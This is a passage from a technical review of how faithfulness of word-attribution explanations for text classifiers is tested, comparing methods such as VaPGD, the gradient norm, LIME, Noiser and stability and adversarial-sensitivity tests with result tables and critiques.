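| Gradient norm | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.196 | 3.448 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.229 | 3.420 |
| Random | 0.202 | 0.853 | 0.162 | 5.394 |

The BiLSTM behaves much like a linear classifier. Integrated Gradients comes within 0.003 of the best comprehensiveness, but it needs more noise than any other method except random. The gradient norm has the second-best noise score, but its comprehensiveness is barely above random. On AG News it also comes second on noise, although its comprehensiveness is 0.061, slightly below random at 0.062. Certify scores almost the same as gradient times input, probably because the bounding functions have nearly the same slope as the classifier when the region is small.

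BERT fits the linear pattern less well. The gradient norm still scores well on the noise test, but LIME, rather than Integrated Gradients, scores best on comprehensiveness. Gradient times input is close to random on the noise test and not far above random on removal, though it would recover the contributions exactly if BERT were linear.

Yin and colleagues suspect that gradient times input does poorly because of saturation, where the gradient is close to zero at some inputs and therefore uninformative. For the text "A very funny movie.", the method gave every word a score of about zero and had a comprehensiveness of 0.33, compared with 0.90 for PGDInp. But high confidence can't be the whole explanation. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the margin between the raw class scores, so a confident prediction shrinks every word's score by the same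 factor without changing their ranking. Yin and colleagues also suggest that positive and negative terms in the dot product cancel out. They did not test this, but it seems a better explanation, since the gradient norm has no such cancellation and did much better on the same text.

### How much the extra attack steps add

On a linear classifier, VaPGD and the gradient norm would produce identical rankings, because the attack would move each embedding in proportion to its gradient norm. They differ only slightly on the real classifiers too:

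| Dataset | BERT, gradient norm | BERT, VaPGD | BiLSTM, gradient norm | BiLSTM, VaPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.546 | 0.542 | 3.448 | 3.420 |
| Yelp | 1.034 | 1.022 | 9.438 | 8.943 |
| AG News | 1.041 | 0.995 | 10.485 | 9.740 |

VaPGD has the best noise score in all six cases, but it improves on the gradient norm by only 1% to 7%. On SST-2, the difference is not statistically significant for either classifier. Yin and colleagues also tuned the size of VaPGD's neighbourhood on 50 development texts, while the gradient norm has nothing to tune. This tuning may account for some of the smaller improvements.

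LIME might have scored better with more samples. Yin and colleagues chose its number of samples from four options, the largest of which was 800, but Nguyen had found that LIME improved greatly on film reviews between 500 and 5,000 samples. On the long Yelp reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness with the BiLSTM was 0.378, about half of leave-one-out's 0.750, so its noise score there may not be the best it can do.

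The area under the curve (AUC) also doesn't show how the methods compare on the few highest-ranked words. In Yin and colleagues' plots for BERT on Yelp, leave-one-out found the most effective small sets of words on both tests, and VaPGD overtook it on the noise test only as the sets grew. The AUC starts at 10% of the tokens, which is 12 tokens in a typical Yelp review. A developer who looks only at the first few words might do better with leave-one-out, even judged by the noise test. This again differs from the linear case, where the gradient norm is best for sets of every size.

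### Words that oppose the prediction

VaPGD and the gradient norm are unsigned, and every other real method in the table is signed. The signed methods need more noise than VaPGD in all six combinations of dataset and classifier. A signed method beats the gradient norm only once, for BERT on AG News, where PGDInp scores 1.028 and the gradient norm scores 1.041.

In the sentence with "hate" that the classifier labelled positive, for example, VaPGD ranks "hate" high, which improves its score on the noise test, whereas an accurate signed explanation ranks the word near the bottom. Some of the gap in noise scores may therefore come from how the methods treat opposing words rather than from how accurately they describe the classifier. Ranking words by the absolute size of their signed scores would help to separate these two causes, but Yin and colleagues did not include that comparison.

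They give another example in which "not" and "hold" together make a sentence negative. Both words are important under the noise test, but "hold" scores lower than "will" on comprehensiveness. They attribute this to removing words, which breaks the interactions between them.

Yin and colleagues found a similar ranking when they explained the dependency parser's decisions on its 100 ambiguous sentences. The noise needed was 3.358 for VaPGD and 3.373 for the gradient norm, compared with 4.315 for Integrated Gradients, 4.529 for LIME and 10.928 for random. LIME again had the best comprehensiveness. Explanations on this task can also be partly checked against a known answer, since in "I saw a cat with a telescope" the parser should need "telescope" to decide what "with" attaches to. VaPGD and the gradient norm both tended to rank such nouns near the top. This evidence is useful because it doesn't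 depend on the noise test, although it assumes that the parser uses the same noun a person would.

### The interpolation test

Yin and colleagues also tried to check whether each score responds to the relative importance of words within the relevant set. For each of 50 SST-2 texts, they took the top four words and replaced them one at a time with random words from the same text, starting with the least important. After each replacement, they calculated how far the score had moved from its starting value, as a share of the change after all four replacements, and plotted these shares as a curve.

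They expected a good score to give a curve that rises throughout and gets steeper, because each replacement removes a more important word than the last. Both curves rose, but the comprehensiveness curve was nearly straight, as if the four words mattered equally, while the noise curve got steeper. They concluded that the noise test better preserves the words' order of importance.

This conclusion is doubtful, because the noise curve would get steeper even if the four words were equally important. Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 1, each of the four words has a gradient norm of 1, and every random word has a gradient norm of 0.25. The formula from the linear case gives:

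| Words replaced | Noise needed | Share of total change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1 |

The last replacement accounts for 72% of the change, although it removes a word no more important than the others. The curve bends because the noise needed is inversely proportional to the length of the combined gradient. If the four words contributed equally to the margin, plotting the fall in the margin after removal would correctly give a straight line. The comparison has another weakness. Yin and colleagues used LIME's words for comprehensiveness and VaPGD's words for noise, so the difference in words could explain the difference between the two curves.

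### Methods that win their own test

Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that Greedy-AS's win may not be surprising, since they designed it for the test. VaPGD has a similar advantage because it uses the same kind of attack as the test. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that any test that perturbs words is also an explanation method, because it assigns importance to the words it changes. For example, a test that deletes one word at a time is just leave-one-out. Checking an explanation against such a test would then measure how similar the two methods are rather than whether the explanation is faithful.

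They demonstrated the problem with BERT on SST-2 by comparing three methods. Leave-one-out deletes a word, while Marg averages over substitutes that BERT considers likely. HEDGE scores a span of words by replacing everything else with padding tokens. Higher is better in each row:

| What the test does | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
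| Replaces the important words with BERT's suggestions | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replaces the unimportant words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method outscores the others on the test that works most like it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use these tests to compare methods.

Other scores also favour certain explanations by construction. Sarpong and Commey describe infidelity, the average squared error when an explanation's scores are used to predict the effect of random perturbations. For a fixed distribution of perturbations, a least-squares formula gives the explanation with the lowest possible infidelity. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports a similar overlap for large language models, where one common score measures whether an explanation accounts for changes in likelihood when parts of the context change.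 The ContextCite method optimises something close to this score.

The objection also applies to the gradient norm, even though researchers used it years before this test existed. If a classifier is nearly linear close to the text, the gradient norm gives almost exactly the answer that scores best. Its good noise scores show that the classifiers are close to linear over short distances, but give little independent reason to trust the gradient norm as an explanation.

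Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, are more optimistic, suggesting that if a score really measures quality, we can search directly for the explanation that maximises it. They did this for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, using RoBERTa on film-review sentences. Their search builds a ranking word by word and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each stage. The resulting explanations had a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, and took slightly less time to compute.

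It also did well on scores the search had not used. On the decision-flip fraction, the label flipped after 25.2% of the words were removed, compared with 28.1% for LIME and 54.5% for the gradient norm. So an explanation optimised for one test can also do well on others. But the decision-flip fraction is similar to comprehensiveness, because both remove words in order of importance. The results from Yin and colleagues are less encouraging for two tests that differ more, since VaPGD does best on the noise test but poorly on the removal test, especially with the BiLSTM.

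### Hsieh and colleagues' reply

Hsieh and colleagues used insertion and deletion scores to try to show that Greedy-AS does well on tests other than its own. Insertion keeps the top-ranked words and replaces the rest, so a higher classifier output is better. Deletion replaces the top-ranked words, so a lower output is better. The main results on the Yahoo! questions use random word vectors as replacements, and an appendix repeats the test with zeros.

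| Explanation | Insertion, random vectors | Deletion, random vectors | Insertion, zeros | Deletion, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 0.21 | 1.56 | 3.64 | 4.60 |
| SHAP | 0.07 | 2.23 | 8.63 | 1.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.06 | 2.96 | 6.31 | 5.64 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.18 | 2.07 | 3.61 | 3.81 |
| Gradient | 0.06 | 2.57 | 2.59 | 5.28 |
| Random | 0.10 | 2.63 | 0.34 | 6.30 |

With random vectors as replacements, Greedy-AS is best on both scores. With zeros, SHAP easily beats it on both, and Greedy-AS comes third. Hsieh and colleagues point out that zeros favor SHAP, Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out because those methods also use zeros. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't make random vectors neutral. On insertion with random vectors, four of the seven explanation methods did worse than a random ranking, which suggests that the replacements disrupted the classifier too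 much for the score to mean much.

They also argue that adversarial noise is the worst case of any perturbation, so a set of words that resists it should resist replacement too. This holds only for replacements no larger than the noise. Swapping a word's embedding for zeros or another vector usually moves it much further than the smallest noise that flips a label. The argument is weaker still for the relevant set, because even if some small change flips the label, an ordinary replacement may not.

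Greedy-AS beats random on all four scores, so it carries information beyond its own test, but the results don't show that it is better than SHAP.

Hsieh and colleagues also asked 30 people with a background in computer science to mark the most relevant words in 30 texts. Greedy-AS matched their choices best overall, with a mean average precision of 0.76, followed by expected gradients at 0.73 and the gradient at 0.71. Hsieh and colleagues see this as further evidence that Greedy-AS finds the words responsible for a prediction, if people can identify those words. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, it is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

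### Bounded noise in large language models

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) extends embedding noise to models that generate text. Noiser is an explanation method, not a test, and it uses random noise instead of an attack. It draws a noise vector $n$ from a normal distribution. For each token separately, a ten-step binary search finds the largest multiple of $n$ that can be added to the token's embedding without changing the model's predicted next token. Noiser then adds the smallest of these multiples, $k_{\min}n$, to each token's embedding in turn and scores the token by how much the probability of the original prediction falls. The published experiments use ten noise vectors to make the results more consistent.

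This is closer to the gradient norm than it looks. Suppose we average over many noise vectors on a linear classifier with two classes. Noise that raises the margin is as likely as noise that lowers it, so to a first approximation the effects cancel. What remains, for small noise, is an average fall of about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)(2p-1)\,k^2\|w_i\|^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class and $w_i$ is the gradient of the margin for token $i$. Since everything except $\|w_i\|$ is the same for every token, the ranking is the one the gradient norm would give. A large language model is not a linear classifier, so Noiser may pick up more than this.

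Random noise also has to be much larger than adversarial noise to change the prediction, because most of it points in directions that don't affect the prediction. In the linear case, it typically has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the embedding. For a 4,096-dimensional embedding, that is 64 times as large. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues limit the noise to keep inputs close to the model's training data, but keeping the prediction unchanged doesn't guarantee that the inputs stay close.

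The experiments used six models from the Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In the Known dataset, the model has to supply a fact, such as the sport LeBron James plays. In LongRA, it has to give a word related to an earlier one, with an irrelevant sentence in between, and in WikiBio it has to continue a Wikipedia article. Each figure below is the sum of soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency, both given as the logarithm of their ratio to the random score, so zero means no better than random.

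| Explanation | Known | LongRA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |

Noiser had the highest total for every model on every dataset. This result is less circular than VaPGD's win on the noise test, because the soft scores are computed by erasing parts of embeddings, not by searching for noise that flips a prediction. Most of Noiser's lead comes from comprehensiveness, though. On sufficiency, it was slightly worse than random for two of the six models on Known and the worst of all ten methods for one model on LongRA.

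The soft scores can also be biased. Huang and Chan showed in 2026 that they can favour methods that assign larger scores on average. Noiser's results predate their correction, and newer methods still use uncorrected scores. For example, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports more than double the soft comprehensiveness of the next-best method on LongRA with GPT-J 6B. We can't tell how much of Noiser's or HETA's lead is real until someone repeats these comparisons with the amount of retained text held equal.

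The search for $k_{\min}$, the point where the prediction changes, may not matter much. When Ghasemi Madani and colleagues skipped it and divided the noise by its expected length instead, the average on Known fell only from 1.81 to 1.72, and scores on both Gemma models improved. Leaving the noise unscaled gave an average of 1.09, so keeping the noise small seems to matter more than the search.

They also gave the top half of each explanation's words to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and asked it to guess the missing word on Known. It succeeded 51% of the time with leave-one-out's words and 45% with Noiser's. This test measures whether the words are informative to another model, not necessarily whether the first model used them.

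*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) also tests whether labels flip, but it replaces words instead of adding noise. A language model rewrites the words that an explanation ranks highest, and the test counts how often this changes the label that Gemma assigns to texts from SST-2, IMDb and AG News. With an instruction-tuned Gemma and gradient-norm explanations on AG News, about 5% of the rewritten texts were more unusual than 99% of the originals, compared with 86% after masking and 98% after replacement with the unknown-word token. With a Gemma fine-tuned for the task, the figure was at most about 5% for every kind of replacement, so how much rewriting helped to keep the texts close to ordinary language depended heavily on how the model had been trained.

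## Comparing explanations before and after words are swapped

The tests described so far change the words that an explanation ranks highest and record how the classifier's output changes. A tester can also swap a few words, explain the new prediction, and record how the explanation changes. Whether the explanation should change depends on how the classifier responded to the swap.

If swapping words flips the prediction, the classifier must have processed the two texts differently, so a faithful explanation should change too. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, call the amount of change adversarial sensitivity and treat a larger change as better. If the swap leaves the output almost unchanged, the explanation should also stay almost the same, a property that Yin and colleagues call stability.

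These requirements don't contradict each other, because they apply to different pairs of texts. Yin and colleagues allow BERT's probability for the original class to change by at most 10 percentage points. Manna and Sett keep a flipped text only if the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 70%. With two classes, the original class then falls from at least 50% to at most 30%, which is at least twice the maximum change that Yin and colleagues allow. Without the 70% filter, a review that went from 51% to 49% positive could count in both tests, which would require opposite results.

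### Swaps that flip the prediction

If $W_x$ and $W_{x'}$ are the importance scores for a text $x$ and an adversarial example $x'$ made from it, adversarial sensitivity is the distance $d(W_x, W_{x'})$, averaged over all the pairs that an attack finds. Manna and Sett use three attacks:

- The word attack ranks words by how much removing each one changes the prediction. It then works down the list, trying up to 50 similar words in each place and keeping the most damaging one, until the label flips.
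- The character attack works in the same way but introduces small spelling changes.
- The third attack changes details such as names, places and numbers, which shouldn't affect the label.

Manna and Sett don't use gradients in any of the attacks, to avoid favouring explanation methods that do. But the word attack could also favour LIME and SHAP, because it picks its targets by leave-one-out occlusion and both methods also measure the effects of removing words. Manna and Sett answer that modern explanation methods don't rely on such ad hoc rankings, which is only partly convincing for LIME and SHAP.

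They intended the 70% filter to remove out-of-distribution inputs. It can't do this reliably, because classifiers can be very confident about nonsense, as Feng and colleagues found. A better reason for the filter is that it keeps the two tests separate.

### The distance between two rankings

The distance is

$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2} = \frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is a version of Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, $d$ is simply the share of word pairs whose order reverses. Identical rankings have a distance of 0, opposite rankings have a distance of 1, and unrelated rankings have a distance of about 0.5.

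Manna and Sett took the formula from *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022), which used Pearson correlation instead of Kendall's tau. Neither coefficient can ordinarily compare lists with different items or lengths, but a swap can change the number of tokens, for example when the classifier splits a misspelt word into several pieces. Manna and Sett therefore chose a generalisation of Kendall's tau that accepts ties and incomplete rankings. They rejected rank-biased overlap because it has a parameter for how far down the list a user is likely to read. They argue that a measure of faithfulness shouldn't depend on assumptions about users.

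### Results for six explanation methods

Manna and Sett tested BERT and DistilBERT on SST-2, on AG News with its original four topics, and on a Twitter dataset labelled for hate speech. These are the BERT results:

| Explanation | SST-2, words | SST-2, characters | SST-2, names and numbers | AG News, words | Twitter, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
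| LIME | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Integrated Gradients, as defined earlier, multiplies by the input (minus the baseline), so it corresponds to the top row. However, the row labelled "Integrated Gradients" leaves that multiplication out.

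Manna and Sett conclude that the two methods without the multiplication aren't sensitive enough and that the other four are. To get one ranking for BERT on SST-2, they combined the rankings from the three attacks with the Kemeny–Young method, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise comparisons. The six methods ranked identically under the word and character attacks, so the combined ranking matches that order. They then did the same for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the rank correlation with leave-one-out scores.

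| Explanation | Rank by adversarial sensitivity | Rank by removal |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients × input | 1 | 3 |
| LIME | 2 | 1 |
| SHAP | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 4 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 6 |
| Gradient | 6 | 4 |

The rankings agree on 11 of the 15 pairs of methods, although the paper stresses the differences. Two of the four disagreements come from Integrated Gradients × input overtaking LIME and SHAP, and its lead over LIME is at most 0.02 for the two attacks that decided the order. The other two come from the plain gradient, which drops below both Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The case that adversarial sensitivity provides new information therefore depends heavily on whether the plain gradient deserves its low score.

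### What a random explanation would score

Manna and Sett did not include random explanations, and the objections in this part and the next are not theirs. An explanation that scores each text at random produces two unrelated rankings, so its adversarial sensitivity is about 0.5. Random scores would have beaten the plain gradient by a wide margin in every experiment. They would also have roughly tied with the "Integrated Gradients" row, which stays between 0.50 and 0.58 for both classifiers, all three datasets and all three attacks.

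That row may be a random explanation. Manna and Sett used ferret, the software library that also produced the scores for the "great nap" review. For the version without the multiplication, ferret's published code averages the gradient along the path from the baseline and then adds up the entries for each token.

In BERT, this sum should be exactly zero. The sum of the gradient's entries is the rate at which the output changes when every entry of a token's embedding increases by the same amount. Such an increase has no effect in BERT because, after adding information about each token's position, the model subtracts from each embedding the mean of its entries. If Manna and Sett ran the same code, their "Integrated Gradients" scores for BERT were only rounding errors.

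The results fit this explanation. The nine distances for BERT lie between 0.50 and 0.55, and the rank correlations with leave-one-out scores lie between -0.04 and 0.00. We would expect a score near 0.5 from noise, though Manna and Sett describe the method as "consistently moderate".

Even if some unfaithful explanations pass the test, it can still be used to reject others, as long as passing is a necessary condition for faithfulness, meaning that every faithful explanation passes. Whether this holds depends on which class the explanation is about.

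### Which class is being explained

In a two-class model, the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" add up to one, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Signed explanations of "positive" and "negative" for the same text therefore have the same scores with opposite signs. If a tester explains the predicted class each time and an attack flips the label, the two explanations being compared are of different classes. The word ranking will largely reverse even if the classifier treats almost every word as it did before.

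In an invented example, a linear classifier labels "a slow, warm, funny film" positive, with a probability of 72%. Replacing "funny" with "comical" changes the label to negative, also with a probability of 72%. The table gives each word's true contribution.

| Word | Before, to "positive" | After, to "positive" | After, to "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny / comical | 2.00 | 0.10 | -0.10 |
| warm | 1.20 | 1.20 | -1.20 |
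| film | 0.05 | 0.05 | -0.05 |
| a | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| slow | -2.30 | -2.30 | 2.30 |

If we explain "positive" both times and treat "comical" as the same item as "funny", only one of the ten pairs, "funny" and "warm", changes order, so the distance is 0.1. If we explain the predicted class each time, the other nine pairs reverse and the distance is 0.9. When there are no ties, the two distances for a signed explanation of a two-class model always add up to one.

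When the tester explains the predicted class, a signed explanation scores higher the less its account of the individual words changes. When the tester explains the same class both times, the true contributions score 0.1 in this example, while random values score 0.5. A faithful explanation can therefore score lower than a random one, so faithfulness doesn't require a large distance. A flipped label may reflect a change in the influence of only one word.

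Unsigned explanations can't reverse in this way. ferret computes the plain gradient with the Saliency function from the software library Captum. This function returns absolute values by default, so ferret's "Gradient" is unsigned, like the gradient norm. ferret keeps the signs for "Gradient × input". The plain gradient's low score may therefore reflect its missing signs more than any lack of faithfulness.

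Manna and Sett do not report which class they explained after the flip, and the software, ferret, allows either choice. According to its documentation, ferret's basic function for explaining a text uses class 1 by default, whatever the classifier predicted. Its function for evaluating samples from a dataset defaults to the predicted class.

The results suggest that they explained the predicted class:

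- With class 1 both times, LIME's score of 0.86 on SST-2 would mean that changing a name or number reversed the order of 86% of word pairs. With the predicted class, it would mean that only about 14% of pairs changed places apart from the reversal, which is much easier to believe.
- On SST-2, changing a name or number gave the highest distances for all four signed methods that work properly and the lowest for the unsigned gradient. This is what we would expect if these attacks disturbed the explanations least.
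- The four signed methods had lower word-attack scores on AG News than on the two-class datasets. With four classes, the scores for the new class are no longer a mirror image of those for the old one. The plain gradient didn't drop, which Manna and Sett note but do not explain.

If reversal accounts for these results, we can estimate the distances for a fixed class by subtracting the signed methods' scores from one. For the word attack on SST-2, this gives 0.24 for Integrated Gradients × input, 0.26 for LIME, 0.29 for SHAP and 0.34 for Gradient × input, compared with 0.17 for the plain gradient. The gap between the gradient and the highest-scoring method shrinks from 0.59 to 0.17. These estimates are rough because the reversal is exact for probabilities but only approximate for the raw class scores that ferret's gradient methods use.

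A better version of the test would explain the same class before and after the swap. It would also compare how much the explanation changes when a swap flips the label with how much it changes when an equally large swap doesn't. Random explanations would then score about zero, because they change just as much in both cases.

### Few successful attacks and a weak classifier

Another problem with the third attack is that it almost never worked. Manna and Sett report an "accuracy after" this attack of 99.42% for BERT on SST-2, although BERT's accuracy before the attack was 92.43%. An attack can't make a classifier more accurate, so the figure is probably the share of attacks that failed, which would mean that 0.58% succeeded.

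SST-2 has about 800 development texts and 1,800 test texts, so the attack produced roughly 5 to 10 pairs, depending on the set used. For DistilBERT, the success rate was 0.38%, or about 3 to 7 pairs. These are too few pairs to make the differences between 0.84 and 0.86 in the column for names and numbers meaningful. Manna and Sett acknowledge that this attack succeeds less often because few texts contain suitable details, but they don't give the number of pairs.

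On the Twitter data, BERT was right only 54.32% of the time and DistilBERT 51.7%, close to chance for two classes. This low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, because an explanation can faithfully show what led to a prediction even if the prediction is wrong. But Manna and Sett justify their test by arguing that users need faithful explanations when a model stops behaving as expected. That argument is weak for a classifier that is normally barely more accurate than chance.

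### Stability under swaps that leave the output alone

To measure stability, Yin and colleagues look for the near-copy of a text that changes its explanation most. If $m(x)$ is the ranking of the words in $x$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, the score is

$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\ \rho\big(m(x), m(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ differs from $x$ in at most four words, and the probability of the originally predicted class changes by at most 0.1 for BERT or 0.2 for the BiLSTM. Checking every combination of synonyms would take too long, so they use a greedy search:

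1. Start with the word that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Try its synonyms and keep the one that changes the ranking most.
3. Move on to the next word in the ranking.
4. Stop after four swaps, or when the output has changed by more than the limit.

The search needs only the explanation's scores and the classifier's output, so it works for every explanation method. A higher correlation is better.

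| Explanation | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, Yelp | BERT, AG News | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, Yelp | BiLSTM, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaPGD | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Gradient norm | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.843 | 0.860 | 0.887 | 0.812 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.761 | 0.767 | 0.849 | 0.815 |
| PGDInp | 0.605 | 0.628 | 0.590 | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.794 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.604 | 0.662 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.816 | 0.753 |
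| LIME | 0.458 | 0.002 | 0.115 | 0.563 | 0.137 | 0.292 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.351 | 0.569 | 0.457 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.735 |
| Gradient times input | 0.336 | 0.559 | 0.390 | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.773 |
| Random | -0.343 | -0.254 | -0.392 | -0.316 | -0.242 | -0.378 |

The random explanations score below zero because they get a new ranking for every near-copy, and the search keeps the ranking that correlates least with the original. LIME has a milder form of this problem because its scores depend on random sampling. They would vary even if the text stayed the same, and the search can pick the run that correlates least with the original.

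LIME had the best comprehensiveness on the long Yelp reviews, but its stability on them was only 0.002 with BERT, perhaps because Yin and colleagues gave it few samples. Running LIME repeatedly on the unchanged text would show how much of the instability comes from sampling, but they don't report such a test.

The swaps are sometimes poor. One near-copy turns "general motors" into "comprehensive motors", and another turns the price of oil per "barrel" into a price per "canon". Two of the published BERT examples change the output by 0.12 and 0.15, although the limit was 0.1. In such cases, the explanation may have changed for a good reason.

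Yin and colleagues found the gradient norm to be among the best methods for stability, while Manna and Sett rank their version of the gradient last for adversarial sensitivity. Both results may reflect the same behaviour. If the importance scores have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.85 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.66, or a distance of 0.17. Manna and Sett found the same distance for the gradient on SST-2 after word swaps that flipped the label. So the gradient's ranking may change about as little when the prediction flips as when it doesn't. The comparison is only suggestive, because Yin and colleagues searched for the largest change and Manna and Sett took an average.

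An explanation has to pass both the stability test and the adversarial sensitivity test before either result is strong evidence that it is faithful. A useless explanation that ranks words by their position in the sentence would be perfectly stable, but it would not change when the prediction flipped. Random scores would do fairly well on adversarial sensitivity but very badly on stability.

### Attacks on explanations

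Ivankay and colleagues had much the same aim as Yin and colleagues, but they describe the search as an attack. Their algorithm, TextExplanationFooler, changes a text so that its explanation changes as much as possible while the predicted class stays the same. It masks each word in turn to see which words affect the explanation most. It then tries up to 15 synonyms with the same part of speech for each word in that order, keeping the one that changes the explanation most. They explain the same class before and after, so the reversal described above can't occur.

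One of their examples is a news story about Romania's efforts to attract an American military base. The attack changed "location" to "places", "romania" to "rumania" and "rumsfeld" to "clinton". The classifier's probability for the topic "world" fell only from 99% to 97%, but the correlation between the Integrated Gradients scores before and after the swaps was -0.07. In a film review, the correlation was 0.18 after the attack replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage".

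The attack, tested on five datasets and six kinds of classifier, changed up to 40% of the words. It worked better than random synonym swaps throughout. For gradients and Integrated Gradients, no kind of classifier was significantly more resistant than the others. Attention scores were harder to change in transformers than in an older network, although scores from BERT's later layers were easier to change than those from its earlier ones.

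An attacker doesn't need access to a classifier to change its explanations. Texts altered to attack one classifier or explanation method also changed the explanations from others, though less strongly. Ivankay and colleagues compiled fixed lists of common replacements, such as "tar" for "oil" and "cinematographic" for "movie". Applying these lists without using the classifier still lowered the correlations.

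They conclude that the explanations "lack faithfulness". This follows only if the classifier reached its decision in the same way for both texts, and they did not check that. Their only requirement for the output was that the predicted class stay the same. In a two-class task, that class's probability could fall from 99% to 51% and the pair would still count against the explanation. Yin and colleagues rule out such cases by limiting how much the probability can change.

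### When the classifier's reasoning really changes

Ju and colleagues had already raised this objection in 2021. Small changes to a text can completely change a classifier's prediction, so they can presumably also change its reasoning while leaving the prediction the same. If they do, a faithful explanation should change too, and a stability test will wrongly penalise it. Ju and colleagues point out that requiring the label to stay the same is a very weak condition, because a two-class model that reasoned at random would still give the same label half the time.

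To show that this can happen, they trained a two-part classifier whose reasoning they could observe without an explanation method. The first part selects some of the words (about 20% for SST-2), and the second part predicts the label from those words alone. If the selection changes, the classifier is certainly using different information. The classifier labeled 85.6% of SST-2 texts correctly.

Ju and colleagues then searched for synonym swaps that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. They counted a synonym as the same word it replaced, so a swap alone could not reduce the overlap between the selections before and after.

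| Share of words the attack could change | Average overlap of selected words (F1) | Texts with no overlap at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 31.8% |
| 20% | 0.18 | 50.5% |

For about a third of the texts, changing a tenth of the words made the classifier base the same prediction on entirely different words. The effect was weaker on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the classifier could select 40% of the words. The average overlap was 0.37 to 0.43 in one part of the dataset and 0.43 to 0.52 in the other.

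This is good evidence that the same label doesn't guarantee the same reasoning, but we can't infer from it how often BERT's reasoning changes in a stability test. A classifier that must either select a word or ignore it can switch abruptly between two nearly equal candidates, while BERT can use both and shift its reliance on them gradually. The average SST-2 sentence also has only 19 tokens, so the classifier selects about four, and a few switches can eliminate the overlap between its selections. Ju and colleagues also did not limit the change in probability.

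Even an unchanged probability doesn't show that the classifier still relies on the same words. If a review contains both "great" and "superb", a classifier might rely on one before a swap and the other afterwards, with the same confidence each time. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that further analysis is needed to tell whether the model or the explanation method causes low stability.

Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanations on classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Both steps should make hidden changes in reasoning less common. But a result for a specially trained classifier may not apply to the ordinary classifier someone wants to explain.

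### Newer definitions of similarity

Two papers from 2025 try to make stability tests fairer. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that two inputs can look alike to people without being alike to the model, so a stability score can reflect how well the model was trained. They therefore count two inputs as similar only if the inputs are close and the model's raw scores for the predicted class are also close. For each image they test, they train a small generative network to produce images that meet this requirement, then average the change in the explanation across those images.

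Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained image classifiers with versions they had stopped training early. An older measure of stability ranked the explanation methods differently for the two versions. The new measure ranked them in the same order, which the researchers take as a sign that it measures the explanation method rather than the model. That is encouraging, but a consistent measure can still miss real changes in reasoning.

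Their limit on the output is also loose. They allow the raw score to change by up to 5, which changes the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150 if the other classes' scores stay the same. A probability of 99.9% could fall to 87%. Yin and colleagues had already set a limit on the output in 2022 that was slightly stricter for confident predictions. The experiments covered only images, so they don't show whether the new definition would change the results for text.

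One of their findings supports using stability alongside other tests. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was the second most stable method but had the lowest score on a removal-based measure. Averaging makes an explanation more stable but not necessarily more accurate.

Burger (2025), in *Improving Robustness Estimates in Natural Language Explainable AI*, changes how the tester compares the explanations. In one example, a patient writes about feeling "really sick" and "worried", and an attack changes these words to "real sickly" and "alarmed". The explanation listed seven words each time:

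| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
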